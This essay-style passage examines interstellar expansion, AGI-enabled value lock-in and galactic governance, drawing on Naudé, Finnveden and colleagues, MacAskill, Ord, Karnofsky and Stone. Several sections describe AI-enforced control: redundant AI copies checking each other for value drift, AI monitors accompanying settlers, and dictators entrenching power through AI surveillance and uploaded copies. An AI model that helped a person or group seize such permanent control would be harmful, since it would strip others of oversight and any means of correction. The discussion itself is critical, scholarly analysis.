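The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced civilisation people meet will probably be an AI and probably be dangerous. He draws on the "dark forest" idea, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, in which civilisations hide because none can be sure of another's intentions or of how powerful it might soon become. In Naudé's model, the Earth broadcasts its position and an alien civilisation can answer, keep quiet or attack. It attacks because he assumes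 that it gains by removing a possible future threat and loses nothing by attacking. He mentions that an attack might reveal the attacker to others, but he leaves this risk out of the payoffs. If attacks revealed the attacker often enough, keeping quiet would be the better choice.

Naudé concludes that people should develop AI faster and expand into the galaxy as a precaution against aliens. That seems reckless, because no one has found any, and Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from humanity's own AI this century at one in ten.

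Seeing no sign of aliens is only slightly reassuring. One of Stone's readers argued that older civilisations have had billions of years to start a galaxy-wide disaster, so humanity's existence suggests that the galaxy is empty, the dangers are exaggerated or the aliens are benign. Stone replied that people could never have existed where such a disaster had already happened. A bubble that began in another galaxy might still be on its way.

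An outside danger would also make limiting expansion less valuable. Suppose aliens add a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each century that people can do nothing about. In Ord's model, the total risk would then be 1,007 in a million with six settlements and 1,060 with 60, so stopping at six would reduce it very little.

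## Can protection be made permanent before expansion begins?

Stone proposes a government able to restrain whole star systems. It would have to exist before the first ship left and last as long as the settlements did. No human government has lasted nearly that long. AI might allow governments to last far longer, because machines could do the work of governing without growing old, and engineers could copy their software exactly.

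### How a rule could last for millions of years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that if somebody built AGI, people could then preserve a detailed record of their values, build AI systems that faithfully acted on it, and stop anyone from interfering. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It doesn't have to be superintelligent.

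A written law is a poor record of values because its authors can't foresee every case. A constitution from 1800 might protect citizens' "papers" without making clear whether that covers the messages on their phones. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore store whole minds, such as uploads of the founders or AI systems that had discussed difficult cases with them at length. When a new case came up, the government could start a fresh copy and ask for its judgement.

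The stored mind would have to survive small hardware faults. Suppose each bit of the file (a 0 or a 1) has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any day. The government keeps three copies, compares them daily and corrects any bit that disagrees with the other two. The vote goes wrong only if the same bit flips in at least two copies on the same day, which has a probability of:

3 × (10⁻⁶)² × (1 − 10⁻⁶) + (10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

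Three in a trillion is still too high for a large file. If the mind took up a thousand trillion bits, or 125 terabytes, about 3,000 of them would go wrong every day. With nine copies, the chance of any error in a million years would be about one in 20,000. With two more copies, it would be about one in 6,000 over a trillion years, which is a million times as long. Engineers also have error-correcting codes, which need much less storage than whole copies.

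These figures assume that the faults are independent. An earthquake could destroy every bit in a data centre at once, so the copies would have to be far apart.

The next step is to build AI systems whose goal is to carry out the stored values. Nobody can yet do this reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think people probably could with enough time and money. They point out that lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment, because the systems would not have to be smarter than people. A government with no rivals could also use methods too slow and expensive for a company racing its competitors, such as spending years studying how a single system works.

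The last step is to prevent disruption. An AI civilisation with nuclear power could wait out the years of darkness after an asteroid strike. Machine soldiers that shared the government's goals would not join a coup. Finnveden and colleagues think a government that already dominated the world could stay dominant if it stopped others from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

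They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology if these threatened its values. To last for billions or trillions of years, it would have to leave before the Sun made Earth uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens or some unknown physical danger. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They don't predict that anyone will build such a society, or claim that people could do so as soon as AGI exists.

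### Would a learning system keep its values?

Error correction can preserve a file perfectly, but an AI that ran a civilisation would have to keep learning. People's values seem hard to separate from their habits and beliefs, which is partly why a new experience can change what someone cares about. If AI systems turn out to be similar, learning could change their values without any fault in the hardware. An AI might also keep its goal but start to understand the words differently. If it had to protect "people", for example, it might come to believe that only uploads were real people.

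Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to catch such changes. The government could start many copies of the original mind, give each one the facts of a problem in a different order, and follow the majority. It could also have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and regularly reset systems to an earlier state. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares consulting the original mind to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

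A vote among copies helps only if they go wrong for different reasons. If each of nine copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of reaching a corrupted judgement, the chance that most of them did would be about one in 80 million. But if some clever argument had a 1 per cent chance of persuading every copy, adding more copies would not reduce that risk.

A sufficiently cautious government could keep such arguments away from its AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could ban some kinds of philosophy, or even stop all technological progress so that it never had to apply its founders' values to a new situation. But without further research, the government might never learn how to prevent a common-mode disaster that could destroy it.

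Holden Karnofsky also takes lock-in seriously, but calls it one of the two weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admits that his main account of it is "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks digital minds could remove most of the causes of past social change, including rulers' deaths, new generations and resource shortages. He is less sure about war, because better technology would not necessarily stop one society from attacking another.

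Robin Hanson had criticised him on this point. By Karnofsky's account, Hanson expects competition to continue until nearly every being alive spends almost all its time working. Hanson later wrote in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that he agreed with most of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, but he chose to disagree about lock-in.

Competition could undermine a promise to protect people even if nobody broke it. Suppose two groups begin with one settlement each. One spends everything on expansion and doubles its settlements each round. The other reserves some resources for the people in its care, so its settlements grow only 1.9-fold each round. After 30 rounds, the first group has about 1.07 billion settlements and the second has 230 million. The share held by the group that protects people has fallen from half to 18 per cent.

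Karnofsky replies that such a future might still be fairly predictable, because we could expect the most productive and aggressive beings to win. He also describes a third future, in which society remains free to change, perhaps because people have deliberately stopped both rulers and competition from fixing its course. Finnveden and colleagues think competition would matter little if one coalition dominated from the start, since no rival could use a small advantage to overtake it. Their answer to Hanson therefore works best if that coalition exists before anyone leaves for other stars.

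### A lock that fits any values

The methods that could make a protection permanent could make almost any other rule permanent too. One government might lock in a rule that every person must have enough land and energy to live on. Another might require everyone to obey a single family. A third, run by AI systems, might forbid the existence of biological humans. The same eleven copies would preserve each rule equally well, whether or not it was good.

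MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. That government might have lasted indefinitely unless outsiders had interfered. A future dictator who could design the beings he ruled might not need to frighten them, because he could make them love him and want him to stay in power.

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. A world government that could probably hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure itself for the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure itself for the next 40. MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it would have about a one-in-six chance of lasting through 17 doubling periods, or 1.3 million years. Its chance would be much better if each period were safer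 than the last.

MacAskill thinks events this century could have effects that last as long as civilisation. He expects about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be to be resolved this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from people. In *What We Owe the Future*, he compares society to molten glass that people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes this picture, including his claim that values are easy to change at first and become rigid later.

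Someone who wanted to protect people might therefore hurry to lock in that protection before anyone locked in something worse. MacAskill points out that a fascist could use the same reasoning to justify locking in fascism. He thinks the urge to act first is one reason to expect lock-in, because almost anyone with firm values can think of a rival they would hate to see in charge.

### Why order matters

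While everyone lives in the solar system, a government on Earth can send orders to any settlement within hours and enforce them within a few years at most. It could refuse to let a ship leave until the crew accepted its laws and carried AI systems that would enforce them. Once the ship had gone, any new law would have to catch up with it. If the ship travelled at 80 per cent of the speed of light, a law that Earth broadcast 100 years after departure would take another 400 years to arrive:

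80 light years ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 400 years

At 99 per cent of the speed of light, it would take 9,900 years. The crew could then ignore it, and police travelling no faster than the ship would not catch up while the ship kept moving.

Leaving without a common government could be a form of lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some feature of the long-term future. One of their examples is independent groups setting off in so many directions that they can never coordinate again. They think settlers who all began with the same stable values could keep those values across the galaxy, and could carry a procedure for settling any differences that had developed by the time they met.

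The first division of territory could also be hard to undo. MacAskill notes that if defending a star system is much easier than conquering it, whoever gets there first may keep it indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would give the most to whichever groups were most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Even a division that seemed fair could turn out to rest on a mistake, and by then the owners might be impossible to remove.

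Settlement can begin before people have decided everything. MacAskill describes small probes that carry AGI and robots, build an industry when they arrive, and set up radio telescopes to receive further instructions. Before such a probe left, its makers would still have to decide whose instructions it should obey and make sure it would keep obeying them. The probe also couldn't rely on a message saying that its makers had been overthrown, since the new rulers might have sent it.

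Stone suggests that one early mistake might not be fatal. A ship launched in the next few decades would be slow, and its crew would probably not rush on to another star. A faster ship could catch up later and invite the crew to join a common government. But if they refused, and star systems were easy to defend, it might be impossible to make them join.

Existing law does little to prevent an early departure. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids countries from claiming the Moon, a planet or any other part of space as territory. It also bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and other worlds. Each government must authorise and keep supervising what its companies do in space, so a private ship to Proxima Centauri would need a government's permission.

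The treaty does not create a court or a police force, and a country can withdraw a year after giving notice. It has no rules about self-replicating probes or AI. Lawyers still disagree about how far it allows companies to own what they mine. It also does not specify how a self-sufficient settlement could become independent, or how to divide other stars among settlers who no longer answer to any country.

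### What a galactic government would have to do

Stone lists six requirements for a government that could stop disasters from spreading across the galaxy:

1. It must spread ahead of human settlement, or at least along with it.
2. Nobody can overthrow it, manipulate it or get round it.
3. It knows every way that someone could cause a galaxy-wide disaster or suffering on an enormous scale.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
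5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing them.
6. It can recognise new alien civilisations, then either extend its rule to them or work with them.

Stone remarks that the third, fourth and fifth requirements more or less describe God, and concludes that only a superintelligence could meet them. No government could meet the third today. He guesses that his list of dangers contains fewer than half of those that exist, and compares himself to an ancient Roman trying to predict how AI might destroy society.

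A reader called Buck thought people would find a way to enforce the law, for instance by sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from doing anything forbidden. Such monitors would meet the first requirement and avoid the long wait for police from Earth. Toby Ord, who has a similar aim, has long thought that humanity should bind all its settlements to a common constitution that forbids them to attack one another, prepare advanced weapons for such attacks or wrongly seize territory.

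The monitors would have to be extremely reliable. With 100 billion settled worlds, Ord's limit on the risk from each is about one in ten trillion per century. If each world had a one-in-a-million chance per century of someone trying to cause such a catastrophe, the monitors could miss no more than one attempt in ten million. They would also have to prevent accidents, which might give no sign of bad intent.

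Another reader, Jacob Watts, proposed a less intrusive system that would look only for preparations for a disaster, immediately delete everything else it saw, and alert other people instead of acting by itself. Stone liked that this protected people's freedom, but doubted that an alert could bring help before someone triggered vacuum decay. Help from Earth would reach Proxima Centauri at least 8.4 years after the alert was sent. A monitor that had to prevent vacuum decay would therefore need the power to stop people on the spot, which would give whoever controlled it power over everyone it watched.

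Stone has since proposed several ways to reduce the danger without creating such a powerful ruler. He argues that a galaxy-wide disaster becomes almost inevitable only if many independent groups have different aims and enough power to cause one. A civilisation could therefore try to change any one of these conditions.

It could forbid any group to control enough energy to start a disaster. If triggering vacuum decay required the energy of ten stars, each group might be allowed one. This would not stop dangers that require little energy, such as self-replicating probes, and ten groups could still trigger vacuum decay by pooling their energy. Stone considers giving an enforcer enough resources to defeat any groups that broke the limit, but worries that the enforcer might become corrupt or cause a disaster itself.

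A civilisation could reduce differences between groups by sending the same AI system to every star. Each new settlement would then add fewer chances for someone to behave differently, but a single flaw in the system could affect them all. Stone is more hopeful that advanced civilisations will come to agree on morality, or at least on the importance of not destroying the galaxy. If they did, much of the danger might disappear without an enforcer. Like Ord, he suggests letting machines collect resources from other stars, which would reduce the number of groups.

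He no longer sounds certain that the dangers are real. Depending on the day, he gives a 20 to 70 per cent chance that they exist and could end a galactic civilisation. He also thinks any detailed plan people make today will probably be very bad, and that working on AI alignment is more useful for now.

### One ruler or many

A government that met Stone's requirements would be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democracy, but a singleton that became a tyranny would have no neighbours to invade it, shelter its exiles or show its people a better way to live.

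MacAskill worries that the people most likely to become global dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator might still give up power or think hard about what would be best for everyone. But he would never have to justify his moral views to anyone who disagreed, and he could keep critics away.

Surveillance on the scale a tyrant might want could become cheap. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI to watch each person all day. In 2022, renting a set of chips that might match the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Renting one set for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world now produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. After 30 years at that rate, the cost would be about $3 trillion a year,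 less than 3 per cent of current world output.

Independent powers would protect people from a single tyrant but not from dangers that spread. Suppose a singleton has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny and otherwise keeps everyone safe. Independent powers never become tyrannical, but have a 1 per cent chance each century of starting a disaster that kills everyone. Over ten centuries, the independent powers have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 80 per cent for the singleton. The two are about equal over 22 centuries, and over 100 the independent powers' chance falls to 37 per cent.

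The comparison depends heavily on whether spreading disasters are possible and whether people could defend themselves. If no such disaster can happen, the independent powers face no risk in this model, and people who had accepted a singleton would have risked tyranny without becoming any safer.

Independent powers could also become tyrannies. Aviel Parrack, one of Stone's readers, pointed out that a galaxy where defence is easy would be safe from conquest, but nobody could rescue people from a cruel government around another star. Parrack suggested that AI systems with great force but narrow authority could stop only the worst abuses and otherwise leave people free. He accepted that such a system might become corrupt, and was unsure whether people should build one.

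Stone wants the government to prevent suffering on an enormous scale because he thinks a galaxy locked into it would be worse than extinction. He considers leaving a deliberate way to end civilisation if the government fails to prevent such suffering. That might appeal to someone who put avoiding suffering above everything else, but it would mean that a system meant to protect against extinction could cause it.

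Two or more countries might be able to bind themselves without creating a singleton. MacAskill describes a treaty that all their military and police AI systems are built to obey. Each country would have to inspect the others' systems to confirm that they really had the treaty as a goal, which would require a much better understanding of how AI works. Such a treaty could also require every interstellar ship to carry monitors that no single country controlled.

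Finnveden and colleagues suggest making a government stable against everything except a few approved kinds of change, such as democratic votes or careful moral reflection. Such a government might permanently forbid killing people but let voters change almost every other law. This would make mistakes easier to correct, provided rulers could not choose who voted. If rulers could design new citizens, as MacAskill expects, they could create a loyal majority and win every election without breaking the written rules.

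### Waiting before leaving

Several of these writers discuss a "long reflection", a period in which humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and then takes as long as it needs to decide what to do with the universe. Ord describes the idea in *The Precipice*. Stone wants this reflection to happen before people send anyone to another star, so that settlers don't carry a bad government with them. But in a reply to Parrack, he says humanity is unlikely to manage it.

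MacAskill also hopes to keep options open. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him as saying that if value lock-in is unavoidable, people should push for open-minded values that leave room for moral exploration. He thinks removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be "even better". The blog criticises him for giving too little attention to individual conscience and to the needs of people alive today.

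If humanity spent 10,000 years reflecting before it expanded, only about two millionths of the reachable galaxies would move out of range, at Ord's rate of one part in five billion a year. The danger of extinction during the wait could matter far more. If the risk were 0.1 per cent a century, humanity would have a 9.5 per cent chance of dying out before it finished reflecting. Independent settlements within the solar system could reduce that risk, though not much if most of it came from AI.

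Some authority would also have to enforce the wait. If thousands of companies could build an interstellar probe, any one of them could begin the expansion while everyone else was still deliberating. The authority would have to watch every launch site and stop unauthorised departures, perhaps for thousands of years.

That authority would hold great power before people had decided how anyone should use it. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a society could gradually become more stable as its members grew surer of their values, so there might be no clear moment when lock-in occurred. MacAskill warns that even if a world committed itself only to a few minimal moral rules, those rules might lead to much wider lock-in over time.
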